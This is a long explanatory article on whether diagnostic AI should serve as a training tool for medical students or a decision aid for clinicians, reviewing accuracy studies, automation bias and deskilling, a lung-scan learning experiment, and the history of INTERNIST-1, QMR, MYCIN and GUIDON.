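# Diagnostic AI as a training tool for medical students or a decision aid for clinicians: choosing the role and managing its risks

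## What diagnostic systems do and the three roles they can play

A diagnostic system is software that takes a patient's findings or images and proposes one or more diagnoses, or flags a possible abnormality. Researchers have worked on such programs since the 1950s. Some hospitals now use them to help read mammograms or spot growths during a colonoscopy. With chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are built on large language models, anyone with a phone can now type in symptoms and get a list of possible diseases.

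The case for using diagnostic AI rests on how often diagnosis goes wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, cites two American estimates. One puts the error rate in outpatient care at 5.08%, or about 12 million adults a year. The other is that about 795,000 people a year die or suffer permanent disability because of a diagnostic error, with fifteen conditions accounting for more than half of that harm. Software that raised a doctor's suspicion of those conditions at the right moment could in principle prevent much of it. But an accurate program helps a patient only if it leads whoever uses it to the right diagnosis, and that depends on whether its role is to teach a student, advise a doctor, or replace the doctor.

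### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after an hour of pressure in her chest. The clinician starts by gathering findings. They ask whether the pain spreads to the arm or the back, and whether it gets worse on the stairs, with a deep breath or after a meal. They then examine her and order an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites older estimates that the patient's history, gathered through questions like these, provides the basis for 75 to 80% of diagnoses.

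The clinician uses the findings to form a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain them. Her list might be heart attack, a clot in the lung, acid reflux, a strained muscle, and a tear in the wall of the aorta. The tear is rare but kills quickly, so it stays on the list until something rules it out. Doctors call such conditions "cannot-miss" diagnoses.

Next the clinician tests the possible diagnoses on the list. A blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, helps distinguish a heart attack from reflux, but not reflux from a strained muscle. If the clinician put the chance of a heart attack at 30% before testing (the pre-test probability), two normal troponin results a few hours apart would make it much lower (the post-test probability). The clinician then moves heart attack down the list. If someone then notices a swollen calf,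 a clot in the lung moves to the top, and the clinician orders a different test.

Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez (2026), in *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, divide diagnosis into two phases, forming hypotheses and then testing them. The first is often fast. An experienced doctor recognises a pattern using illness scripts, which are stored outlines of how a disease typically arises and presents. The second is slower and more deliberate. According to Sánchez, research shows that gaps in knowledge contribute to errors about as much as biased thinking does, so the fast phase is not mainly to blame. If so, software that fills those gaps should help, though the review found no study that tested this directly.

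### Rule-based programs, image detectors and language models

The oldest kind of diagnostic system applies rules or probabilities that people wrote down in advance. It takes coded findings (an age, a tick for chest pain, a tick for sweating) and returns a ranked list or an alert. Anyone can inspect the rules, so errors can be traced. The approach copes badly with findings that nobody thought to code, and online symptom checkers, many of which work this way, reached accuracies of only 20 to 40% in the evaluations that Breda and colleagues cite. Older designs still outperform language models on some tasks. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, from February 2026, compared seven language models with Exomiser, a program that ranks genetic diseases by matching a coded list of the patient's features. On 5,213 published case reports,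 Exomiser put the right disease first in 35.5% of cases and the best language model did so in 23.6%, though stronger language models have come out since.

An image detector is a neural network trained on large numbers of labelled images. It takes one type of image, such as a mammogram, a photograph of the retina or live video from inside the bowel, and outputs a score, a box around a suspicious spot, or a yes or no. It detects only what its makers trained it to detect. For example, a detector for collapsed lungs could analyse the woman's chest X-ray and raise no alert even though her aorta was tearing.

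A language model can take text, and often images, and write a ranked differential, explain it and suggest which tests to order next. It can also interview the patient. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, describe AMIE, a Google system that keeps a running summary of the patient, a working differential and a list of missing information, and chooses its next question to fill the gaps. Before giving an assessment, it repeats the story back so the patient can correct it. Another system, Dr. CaBot from Harvard Medical School, writes out its reasoning from the first list to the final diagnosis. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, warns that a generated explanation may not match the computation behind the answer, so a clinician still has to check the answer, even though the explanation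 can be persuasive.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a yes-or-no output. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system correctly leaves unflagged. For recognising heart failure, *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure*, a hospital study from October 2026, gives ChatGPT Plus a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 86%. Apply those figures to 1,000 breathless patients, of whom 100 have heart failure:

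| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| No heart failure | 126 | 774 | 900 |

The system misses 13 sick people and raises 126 false alarms. Of the 213 patients it flags, only 87, or 41%, have heart failure. In a group where half the patients had the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 86% of the flags correct. The difference comes entirely from how common the disease is in each group. Makers can also lower the score at which a system flags a patient, which catches more disease but produces more false alarms.

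A differential diagnosis is a list of possible diagnoses, so researchers usually score it by how often the right one comes first or appears in the top three or five.

### How accurate current systems are on their own

The best-known recent test is a Harvard-led study by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* in April. The study tested OpenAI's o1-preview on several sets of written cases. The part that made the news tested its successor, o1, on the records of 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two senior physicians worked from the same records, and two others scored every differential (the list of possible diagnoses) without knowing whether a person or a machine had written it. The percentages below show how often the list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

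| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The lead was largest at triage, where information is scarcest. But the comparison was with only two doctors, both specialists in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine (Fortune, 2026), and they worked from text alone, without seeing the patient. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, pointed out that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make a decision in real time. Two results from the written cases are also relevant to chest pain. After a test result, o1-preview estimated the probability of cardiac ischaemia (a heart muscle short of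 blood) much better than the clinicians in the comparison. But in a set of teaching cases, it was not significantly better than physicians at listing the cannot-miss diagnoses.

Both models are now old, and newer ones have followed. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared eight physicians with a clinical system called Doctorina and four general models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, in 150 simulated primary care consultations in Polish. In this study, the physicians and AI systems had to draw out the information themselves. Doctorina's first diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 82.0% of cases, compared with 57.0% for the physicians.

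Real patients are messier than simulated ones, so two studies of real users are valuable. Breda and colleagues put a symptom-interviewing program into a Fitbit app, where 13,917 people used it. In 517 cases with a diagnosis from the person's own doctor, the odds that the program's top five included that diagnosis were about two and a half times the odds for lists by clinicians who read the same chat. The clinicians were at a real disadvantage because they could not ask their own questions. The program also did better when it interviewed people first than when it let them steer the conversation. AMIE's trial was smaller but closer to ordinary care, with 100 patients chatting with the system a few days before a clinic appointment. AMIE's list included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the diagnosis was in its top three in 75%. Blinded raters judged AMIE's differentials about as good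 as the clinicians', but the clinicians had read AMIE's transcript beforehand, so the two were not independent. The clinicians' treatment plans were more practical and cheaper than AMIE's.

One prominent result seems to point the other way. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 29 cases step by step. Once they had all the information, the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, but they often failed more than 80% of the questions on differential diagnosis. The marking probably explains much of this, because a list earned credit only if it held every correct option and no wrong one. The team also left the models' optional reasoning settings off. The result shows that the lists were seldom perfect,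 but they could still have been better than a doctor's.

Average accuracy can also hide rare, serious mistakes. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had specialists rate thousands of possible actions in cases that primary care doctors had referred for advice. In the 2026 version of the study, following a system's recommendations risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than four fifths of the severe errors were omissions of something important, which a reader can catch only by thinking of the missing item unprompted.

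### One patient, three roles

The earlier case of the woman with chest pain can illustrate all three roles. The language model is the same in each, and only how people work with it changes.

Suppose first that a doctor is already treating the woman while a student works through her case. The student takes the history, writes down a differential and defends it. Only then does the system show its own list, mark the aortic tear that the student left off, and ask which findings would point to it. Used this way, the system is a training tool, meant to make the student better at diagnosing without it. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez recommend that students reason through the case before seeing the system's list, though they offer this as a proposal, not a tested result. The woman's care does not depend on the system. Whether the training worked becomes clear later, when the student sees another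 patient with chest pain and has no system to consult.

When the emergency doctor uses the system, it reads the triage note and the electrocardiogram report and returns a ranked list with the lung clot in second place. The doctor, who had been thinking only of the heart, looks at the woman's legs and orders a scan. The system is acting as a decision aid, advising a qualified clinician who diagnoses a real patient. It succeeds if the doctor diagnoses more patients correctly with it than without it, which is hard to establish. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review from September 2026, describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the system's list 84.2% of the time. But they had seen the list before choosing, so the figure measures only agreement, which could come from advice that was persuasive but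 wrong.

In the last version, the woman describes the pressure to an app at home before any doctor is involved, and the app tells her either to call an ambulance or that she has reflux. Here the system is a stand-in, meaning that its output serves as the diagnosis and no clinician forms an independent view. Her only protection is the system's accuracy. Stand-ins already exist for narrower tasks. Sánchez describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist reading the images. In a trial with 900 people, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, so it missed about one affected person in eight. Because the eye disease progresses slowly and screening is repeated, a later round may catch a missed case, but a heart attack leaves no time for another round.

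A system's role depends on how people use it, not on the product's label. If the emergency doctor is busy and signs off on whatever diagnosis the system lists first, no clinician has formed an independent view, and the decision aid has become a stand-in for the doctor.

### Automation bias and three kinds of lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts this. It produces errors of commission, where wrong advice displaces a correct judgement, and errors of omission, where a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared.

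Other risks build up over months or years. Deskilling means losing a skill, never-skilling means failing to acquire one because the system did the work that would have taught it, and mis-skilling means learning the system's errors as correct practice. Greengrass traces all three to illness scripts, the mental patterns that let clinicians recognize a disease quickly, which can fade from disuse, never form, or form wrongly. A senior doctor can lose existing scripts, while a student may never build them and would find it hard to notice. How often any of this happens is uncertain, and the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) finds little evidence so far of widespread deskilling.

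### How many doctors and students use these tools

Doctors mostly use AI for tasks other than diagnosis. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 US physicians. Its headline figure of 81% counts awareness of AI as well as use. In the survey, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, most often for summarising research, but only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. While 28% worried about losing skills themselves, 70% worried about skill loss among current students and residents.

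Figures for students are less reliable because few answer the surveys. *Health Professional Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements* (Kotzki, Massonnet Turner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students at one French university in 2025, and 8.5% of those invited replied. Of the 388 who answered, 52.6% had used generative AI on placements, including 33 of the 69 medical students. *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT* (Xu, Speakman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 177 medical students in the United States in late 2024, with an estimated response rate of 2.3%. Of these, 88.7% had used ChatGPT, and 42.7% of the users had asked it for a differential diagnosis. ChatGPT is a general chatbot and does not ordinarily require students to commit to an answer before seeing one. Of the users, 46.5% said they cross-checked its responses half the time or less.

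## Choosing between teaching students and advising clinicians

A program that answers immediately suits a doctor with a sick patient but may not suit a student. If the doctor treating the woman with chest pain has not thought of a torn aorta, a decision aid should name it right away. A student working through her case may learn more by missing the tear and then finding out, so a training tool may have to withhold the answer at first.

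| | Training tool | Decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| User | A student, with a teacher or supervising doctor behind them | A qualified clinician responsible for the patient |
| Timing | After the student has committed to an answer | As soon as the advice could change what the clinician does |
| Output | Questions, hints, comments on the student's own list, and only then the answer | The best available answer, short enough to read on a busy shift |
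| Measure of success | The student diagnoses new cases better with the system switched off | Clinicians diagnose more patients correctly with the system than without it |
| Cost of an error | The student learns something false and may repeat it for years | A patient may get the wrong treatment that day |

Decision aids and training tools have different measures of success, and these can conflict. A decision aid can raise accuracy without teaching its users anything, while a good training tool can seem to fail during the lesson because students get more cases wrong when they have to struggle. A hospital that compares products only by how well people do while using them will end up with a decision aid, even if it wanted a training tool.

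### INTERNIST-1 and the "Greek Oracle"

Developers faced a version of this choice fifty years ago with INTERNIST-1, a program for general internal medicine that a team at the University of Pittsburgh began in the early 1970s. Jack Myers, a physician whom other doctors consulted on their hardest cases, led the medical work and took the findings for each disease from published research rather than memory. Miller (2010), who joined the project as a medical student in 1973, gives an insider's account in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*.

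The program stored a profile of each disease, with an average of 85 findings. Each finding had a score from 0 to 5 for how strongly it suggested the disease and a score from 1 to 5 for how often patients with the disease had it. Jaundice scored 1 and 3 for alcoholic hepatitis, because the disease is an unusual cause of jaundice but about half of patients with the disease have it. The user typed in everything known about the patient, using the program's vocabulary of several thousand terms. The program then scored the diseases, picked the leading candidates and asked questions to distinguish between them. Once it chose a diagnosis, it repeated the process for any findings that diagnosis didn't explain.

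A consultation typically took 60 to 90 minutes and required an account on a computer facility at Stanford. The program also could not represent the order of events. Pain that starts around the navel, moves to the lower right and is then followed by fever points to appendicitis, but INTERNIST-1 received these findings as a plain list. Pople, the team's computer scientist, designed a successor that could handle time and severity. Myers worked out that filling it with medical knowledge would take one person a century.

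The developers objected mainly to the doctor's role, which was to hand over the whole case and wait for a verdict. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that this ambitious model helped explain why so few doctors had adopted such programs. In his history, Miller adds that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard; they get stuck at a particular point and want help with it.

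Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which ran on a personal computer, used the same store of knowledge but left the doctor in charge. Its tools each took seconds or minutes to use. A doctor could look up which findings best confirm lupus, or enter four findings and get a ranked list of diseases. The doctor could also name a diagnosis, and QMR would list the findings that diagnosis would explain, the expected findings that were absent, and what to check next. QMR could also generate simulated patients for trainees to diagnose.

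So the same body of knowledge served both roles, through different tools. Miller attributes this to an early decision to keep medical facts separate from the procedure for using them. MYCIN, a program for infectious diseases, mixed the two in its rules, which caused trouble when William Clancey tried to teach from those rules with a tutoring program called GUIDON.

QMR was no lasting success either. Capable physicians could not use it productively after a one-hour lecture. They needed to work through their own problems with an experienced user beside them. Miller, one of QMR's designers, suspects that sales later faltered because of poor training.

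Some objections to the oracle model, in which a clinician enters a whole case and waits for the answer, no longer apply. A language model reads an ordinary note in seconds and can follow the order of events. It still has only what someone typed, however, whereas the clinician has seen the patient. Its speed also makes it easier to consult than INTERNIST-1, which worked the same way but put people off by taking 90 minutes.

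### An experiment that put AI in the lesson, the test or both

The best direct evidence on this choice comes from an experiment at a teaching hospital in China, described in *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught medical trainees with no experience of reading scans to tell cancerous from harmless lung nodules (small spots) on CT scans.

An early version of the paper reported one experiment with 336 students. A later version, *Human Learning from Predictive Algorithms*, added a second experiment with 240 more, for a total of 576. The newest version keeps both experiments and slightly revises some figures. For example, the gain from using AI throughout is now 13.5 percentage points instead of 13.7.

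In the first experiment, every student heard a one-hour lecture and then watched a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases. For half of them, the workshop showed an AI system's output on each case: a green outline around the nodule, an estimated probability of cancer, and seven measurements such as volume and density. The other half saw the same cases with the same instructor but without the output. Each student then judged 30 new scans. Half the students from each version of the workshop had the AI output on screen during this test, which made four groups of 84.

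Fifteen of the 30 scans showed cancers that pathologists had confirmed after surgery. The other 15 showed nodules that had not changed significantly in three years. On its own, the AI classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly. The researchers warned students that it could be wrong. The last two columns below show the study's averages converted to counts per student.

| AI in the lesson | AI in the test | Scans judged correctly | Cancers missed (of 15) | False alarms (of 15) |
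|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Yes | No | 71.0% | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| No | Yes | 75.5% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% | 2.5 | 3.1 |

Students who had AI only in the test were 7.7 points more accurate than students who never had it, but their recall (or sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught) was 8.3 points lower. They raised far fewer false alarms but missed about one more cancer each. This trade-off is usually bad for patients, and the accuracy figure doesn't show it.

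Students who had AI only in the lesson scored 3.2 points higher than the control group when they worked alone, or about one more correct scan in thirty. Their recall was 4.1 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. The paper's discussion treats recall as having dropped both in this group and in the group that had AI only in the test, but only the second group's drop is well established.

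Students who had AI in both the lesson and the test were the most accurate, and their recall was 12.6 points higher than that of students who first used the AI in the test. He and colleagues think the lesson gave students a better mental picture of what cancer looks like. That may be so, but these students had also practiced reading the AI's display, and the study's design cannot separate the two effects. Even this group, at 81.3%, did slightly worse than the AI alone, at 83.3%.

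### How students treated wrong advice

Students who had the AI in both the lesson and the test were better at accepting its correct answers than students who had it only in the test, but no better at rejecting its wrong ones. When the AI was right, they mistakenly disagreed with it 15.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the test-only group. On the five scans where the AI was wrong, they disagreed with it 65.5% of the time, compared with 66.7%, so both groups gave the AI's wrong answer about one time in three.

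He and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from a second analysis, which counts the AI as calling a scan cancer only if it gave a probability of at least 95%. By that standard, the AI was wrong on 13 scans, and students who had AI in the lesson disagreed with it on those scans more often than students who did not (81.2% against 70.5%). But at least eight of the 13 scans must be cancers to which the AI gave a probability between 50% and 95%, and the students were shown that percentage rather than a verdict. The first analysis is the better guide because the second counts a student who called one of these scans cancer as disagreeing with the AI, even though the AI had rated cancer more likely than not.

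### Learning from the aid itself

The second experiment produced a surprise. One group of 80 had no AI at all. A second had the plain lesson, then AI for the first 15 test scans and none for the last 15. A third saw a reduced AI output in the lesson, with only the outline and the probability, and worked alone after that. On the last 15 scans, which everyone judged unaided, the groups scored 77.8%, 87.7% and 82.4%. (These figures should not be set beside those of the first experiment, because they cover only half the scans.)

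Students learned more from fifteen scans with a decision aid than from fifteen scans of practice alone. Their recall was also 10.3 points higher. This suggests that one product can serve as both an aid and a teacher.

He and colleagues spell out the conditions attached to the result. The scan stayed in full view, the student still had to decide, and a cash prize for the top 3% of performers gave students a reason to think. A chatbot that writes out a finished differential diagnosis leaves the student much less to do. He and colleagues cite a study in which school students who got complete solutions to mathematics problems from a GPT model later did worse without it.

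Training with one system may also make students err alike. The researchers grouped the answers from the first experiment into hypothetical committees of three that decided by majority vote. If three readers are each right 71% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority should be right about 80% of the time (0.71³ + 3 × 0.71² × 0.29). Committees of students who had AI only in the lesson were right 73.3% of the time, because their members tended to get the same scans wrong. Committees whose members had AI only in the test were right 82.6% of the time, close to the 84.9% expected from unrelated errors. Second opinions in a hospital are therefore less useful if everyone trained with the same system.

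### What a 25-minute lesson can show about lasting skill

All of these scores come from the same short programme of lecture, workshop and test. Nobody tested the students again a week or a year later, and people forget a great deal in that time. The gain in unaided scores from using AI in the lesson was small even at first, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 6.3 points. Because of the short time span, which He and colleagues acknowledge, the scores can't establish that the students acquired a lasting skill.

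The task was also narrow. Students looked at one organ and chose between two answers, and half the scans showed cancer, far more than a doctor would see in routine screening. Students didn't take histories or list possible diagnoses. The experiment refutes the blanket claim that AI in training stops people learning, but it doesn't show how using a language model throughout four years of medical school would affect students.

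Harm from dependence could also take longer than an afternoon to appear. He et al. cite Sundaresan and Guler (2025), who found that organisations adopting clinical recommendation systems later learned more slowly from experience. That evidence covers real care over a longer period, but it is correlational, and organisations that adopt such systems may differ in other ways. Testing the same students on new scans some months later, without AI, would be more informative than either study.

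### Training first, aid first or both

People who would put training first argue that a lost skill can come back, but one that never formed may never develop. Simar Bajaj, a medical student at Stanford, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon at Johns Hopkins, made this case in the *Guardian* in August 2026, according to IT之家's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. They say a trainee asked for possible diagnoses used to produce an incomplete list, feel embarrassed and remember the omission. Now the trainee can get a nearly perfect list from AI without feeling embarrassed or remembering what they would have missed. They propose that trainees regularly handle cases without AI, as pilots practise flying by hand.

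The case for training first is partly practical. *Schooled by AI* (Yousry, 2026) opens with American residents on a mission trip in Uganda who lost their power supply and therefore their AI tool. But the case rests mostly on argument, and the lung experiment is evidence against its strongest form.

The case for putting decision aids first is that patients are being harmed now, while the benefit of better teaching arrives years later. In the lung experiment, AI help during the test raised accuracy more than twice as much as AI help during the lesson. *Human Learning from Predictive Algorithms* notes that many countries are short of specialists, and that AI might let novices do some of their work. That idea needs caution, because novices with a good aid and no training in its use were the most likely of all to send a cancer patient home. The argument is much stronger for experienced clinicians,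 whom this experiment did not include. Rachael Bedard, a physician who also teaches, contrasts experienced doctors with trainees in The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026).

Doing both has produced the best results, at least on the day of the test. It also matches how some trainees say they already work. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants typically described forming their own diagnoses first and then asking a language model what they had overlooked. One said they let themselves be inspired but not persuaded. These self-reports are flattering, and forming a diagnosis first is an easy step to skip on a busy day.

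On balance, experienced clinicians have good reason to start with a decision aid, and students with a training tool. An institution with both groups needs a separate way of working for each. Giving everyone the same login and screen is the weakest option.

### When students use tools made for clinicians

The most common arrangement is role drift, in which people use a system in a role its makers did not design it for. Usually, a decision aid becomes a teaching tool. A company builds a tool to answer doctors' questions quickly, and learners start using it because it is free and good.

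OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers clinical questions from the medical literature, is the clearest case. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) summarises a study of its use by 952,008 verified US clinicians, published in *JAMA* in October 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Physicians within ten years of graduating used it about two and a half times as much as their share of the workforce would predict. Residents and fellows, who are qualified but still in training, came next at 1.84 times. In the survey *Resident resource use in clinical settings*, 23 of 39 residents at one institution named it as a resource they consulted daily or weekly.

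Only 13.9% of physicians' questions concerned diagnosis, while about a third concerned treatment. The study measured only use, and three of its authors work for the company. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article, reports that the journal's own editorial left open whether such answers strengthen learning or bypass it.

The *JAMA* figures leave out students, but OpenEvidence is trying to reach them too. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* describes a free service that explains the reasoning behind correct answers to the US medical licensing exam. Reading a good explanation is useful, but it is very different from having to produce one.

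Students also drift into using general chatbots for clinical work. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 33 medical students had used ChatGPT to help write clinical notes, and 19 of them were in their first or second year, when most would have had little practice writing notes. Fewer than a third of all respondents had received any teaching about AI in their curriculum.

A training tool can also end up being used in patient care, as when a student on a ward types a real patient's findings into a program made for practice cases. The program may never have been tested on real patients, and the medical device rules it had to meet depend largely on the purpose its maker declared. A warning in the manual is weak protection. Controlling who can log in and what each person sees works better.

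### Questions for choosing a role

Suppose a teaching hospital can buy a language model that reads the triage note in its emergency department and lists possible diagnoses. Senior doctors, residents and visiting students could all open it. The questions below follow from the evidence above. Their order matters because a hospital that starts by asking which product scores highest has in effect already decided to use the model as a decision aid.

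1. Whose diagnoses should improve, and by when? The department wants to miss fewer serious conditions this year, so it is looking for a decision aid. If the aim were better doctors in five years, it would need a training tool.

2. Can each user diagnose these patients without the system? The senior doctors can, and the residents can for common conditions. New students can't, so on a real patient they would have no independent view to weigh against the advice. They should not act on it unless a doctor has assessed the patient separately.

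3. How long does an error take to do harm, and who could catch it first? With chest pain there may be only minutes, and the doctor at the bedside may be the only check. The list should therefore appear promptly, and residents should take uncertain cases to a senior doctor instead of back to the system.

4. Who will see the screen in practice? Students stand next to residents and will read whatever is there. The department can have them write down their own list before they look, which costs a minute or two and no new software. Where the patient cannot wait, the student's exercise can.

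5. Can the product do the other job as well? The hospital would also like to teach with it. It should ask the seller to demonstrate, on old cases, that the system can wait for a student's list and then comment on that list. If the system can only give answers, the hospital needs a different product for teaching.

6. What result would count as failure? For the doctors, the department should compare correct diagnoses with and without the system, and count missed conditions separately from false alarms, since the lung students improved on one while getting worse on the other. For the students, it should compare those who used the system with those who did not, on new cases, some months later and with the system off. It should write down both thresholds before anyone logs in, because a popular tool is hard to take away.

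## Building a diagnostic system that teaches

William Clancey developed GUIDON, the tutoring program mentioned earlier, in the late 1970s as a doctoral student at Stanford University. It taught from the rules of MYCIN, a program that identified the bacteria probably causing a serious infection and recommended drugs. GUIDON could discuss almost any case that MYCIN could solve, but it taught less than Clancey had hoped, for reasons that still matter to anyone turning a decision aid into a training tool.

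### How GUIDON taught from MYCIN's rules

MYCIN held about 450 if-then rules, which its developers had drawn from physicians over four years. Clancey's *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* gives rule 578 as an example. It concerns meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. If a patient has bacterial meningitis and serious burns, and nobody has seen organisms in the stained sample, there is "suggestive evidence" that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is among the causes. The rule gives this conclusion a certainty of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

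The program worked backwards from its conclusions. To find out which bacteria to treat, it gathered every rule that could identify one and tried to establish each rule's conditions. It treated a condition such as "the type is bacterial" as a new question with its own rules, and continued until it reached a fact only the doctor could supply, such as whether the patient had burns.

In GUIDON the student played the consultant. The program described a patient from a library of more than 100 physician-approved cases, and the student asked for findings and proposed causes. MYCIN had already solved the case, so GUIDON had a full record of which rules applied and what each one needed. GUIDON's own 200 or so tutoring rules contained no medicine, so they could be used with other subjects. When the developers swapped in rules about structural engineering, they had the tutor discussing floor sections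 within about an hour, according to *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986).

GUIDON also needed a student model, a running estimate of what the student knows. It used an "overlay" model, which treats the student's knowledge as a subset of the expert's. For each MYCIN rule that applied to the case, GUIDON estimated whether the student had considered it, based on the student's answers, earlier sessions and year of training, and on the rule's difficulty.

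In one sample session, the student proposed three bacteria, including *Pseudomonas*. Three facts about the patient pointed to *Pseudomonas*: burns, a low white cell count, and an infection that began in hospital. But the last two also pointed to *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which the student had not mentioned. GUIDON therefore judged it more likely that the student had used the burns and less likely that the student had used the other two facts. Two questions later, it asked which facts suggested *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*.

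The approach was clever, but an overlay cannot represent a student's false belief, or a good reason that the expert program lacks. Clancey planned to add simple variations on the rules so that the model could also recognise misunderstandings.

Deciding when to interrupt was harder. If a student pursued a line of questioning that MYCIN had not needed, the tutor could step in at once or wait for the student to see that it was unproductive. Clancey did not settle on one answer and built GUIDON so that teachers could try different policies. In the working version, the student led the questioning, one topic at a time. The program offered more when the student asked for help, proposed a cause, or had gathered enough information to settle the topic. Early sessions had taught Clancey that raising everything made a tutor tedious, so the program scored each medical rule for interest to choose what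 to bring up. A rule that strongly contradicted an existing belief scored 0.90, and one that hardly changed what was already believed scored 0.05.

### Why rules good enough for advice taught poorly

A pivotal moment for Clancey came when a student suggested meningococcus, a common cause of meningitis, and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON marked the reason as wrong, even though MYCIN had a rule linking ages 15 to 55 with that bacterium. MYCIN had not yet established the rule's other conditions, so it had drawn no conclusion, and GUIDON would have rejected any reason the student gave. The student was reasoning like a doctor, who jumps to a likely cause on partial evidence and then tests it.

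The problem was how the physicians and programmers had written the rules. Clancey and Letsinger analyzed a rule about pneumococcus, another cause of meningitis, in *NEOMYCIN*, their 1981 paper on a replacement. The rule's five conditions serve quite different purposes.

| Condition in the rule | What it is there for |
|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis | Strategy: settle the general question first |
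| The meningitis is bacterial | Strategy: then narrow it down |
| Only circumstantial evidence is available | Weighing evidence: a companion rule gives the clue less weight when the laboratory has seen organisms |
| The patient is at least 17 | Common sense: stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic |
| The patient is an alcoholic | The medical clue |

Only the last line contains something a student should remember about pneumococcus. MYCIN stored all five lines in the same form, so GUIDON could not show a student which one mattered or why the others came first. The program did not even record that pneumococcus is a bacterium.

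The reason behind the clue was missing too. Alcoholics tend to breathe in their own secretions, which carries bacteria from the mouth to the lungs, and their defences against infection are weaker. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey illustrates why such reasons matter with a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and discolours them. Only someone who knows this can see when to break the rule, because stained teeth are better than death if no other drug will work.

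A doctor using MYCIN needed only a sound conclusion. The developers also couldn't simply have asked their experts to fill in the gaps. Clancey found that physicians often struggled to justify rules they believed and followed, because with practice they had long since stopped needing the intermediate steps. Beginners still need those steps, at least to help them remember the rule.

MYCIN's questions were also a poor model for students. It worked through possible bacteria in whatever order people had entered the rules, so it might ask about alcohol, then ear infections, then a removed spleen, with no apparent connection between them. Its knowledge also didn't cover how to get from a headache and a fever to suspecting meningitis. Students have to learn that step, but doctors consulted MYCIN only after they had taken it.

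### How NEOMYCIN separated facts from strategy

NEOMYCIN rebuilt the same knowledge in two parts. One part held medical facts: a hierarchy of diseases, the causes of symptoms, and associations between symptoms and the diseases they suggest, such as a stiff neck and headache with meningitis. Clancey and Letsinger also added other explanations for headache and fever, so that the system had alternatives to meningitis to consider.

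The second part held the strategy, in rules that named no disease. One rule was to ask a question that would distinguish two conditions on the differential when they differed in some feature, such as how quickly they develop. Another was to consider unusual causes. For bacterial meningitis, the program looked up which causes the medical part listed as unusual. The program revised its differential as it went, much as a clinician does.

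Much of the strategy came from watching a good teacher, the Stanford physician Tim Beckett. Clancey and Letsinger recorded him interrupting students as they questioned a classmate who was playing a patient. His advice rarely depended on the disease. He told the students to ask a few general questions before specific ones and to avoid "leaving out the important things on top". Clancey, who had no medical training, found that knowing this procedure let him ask sensible questions about cases he did not understand. He could say that he ought to be thinking of the serious causes but did not know what they were, which is very useful for a student to be able to say.

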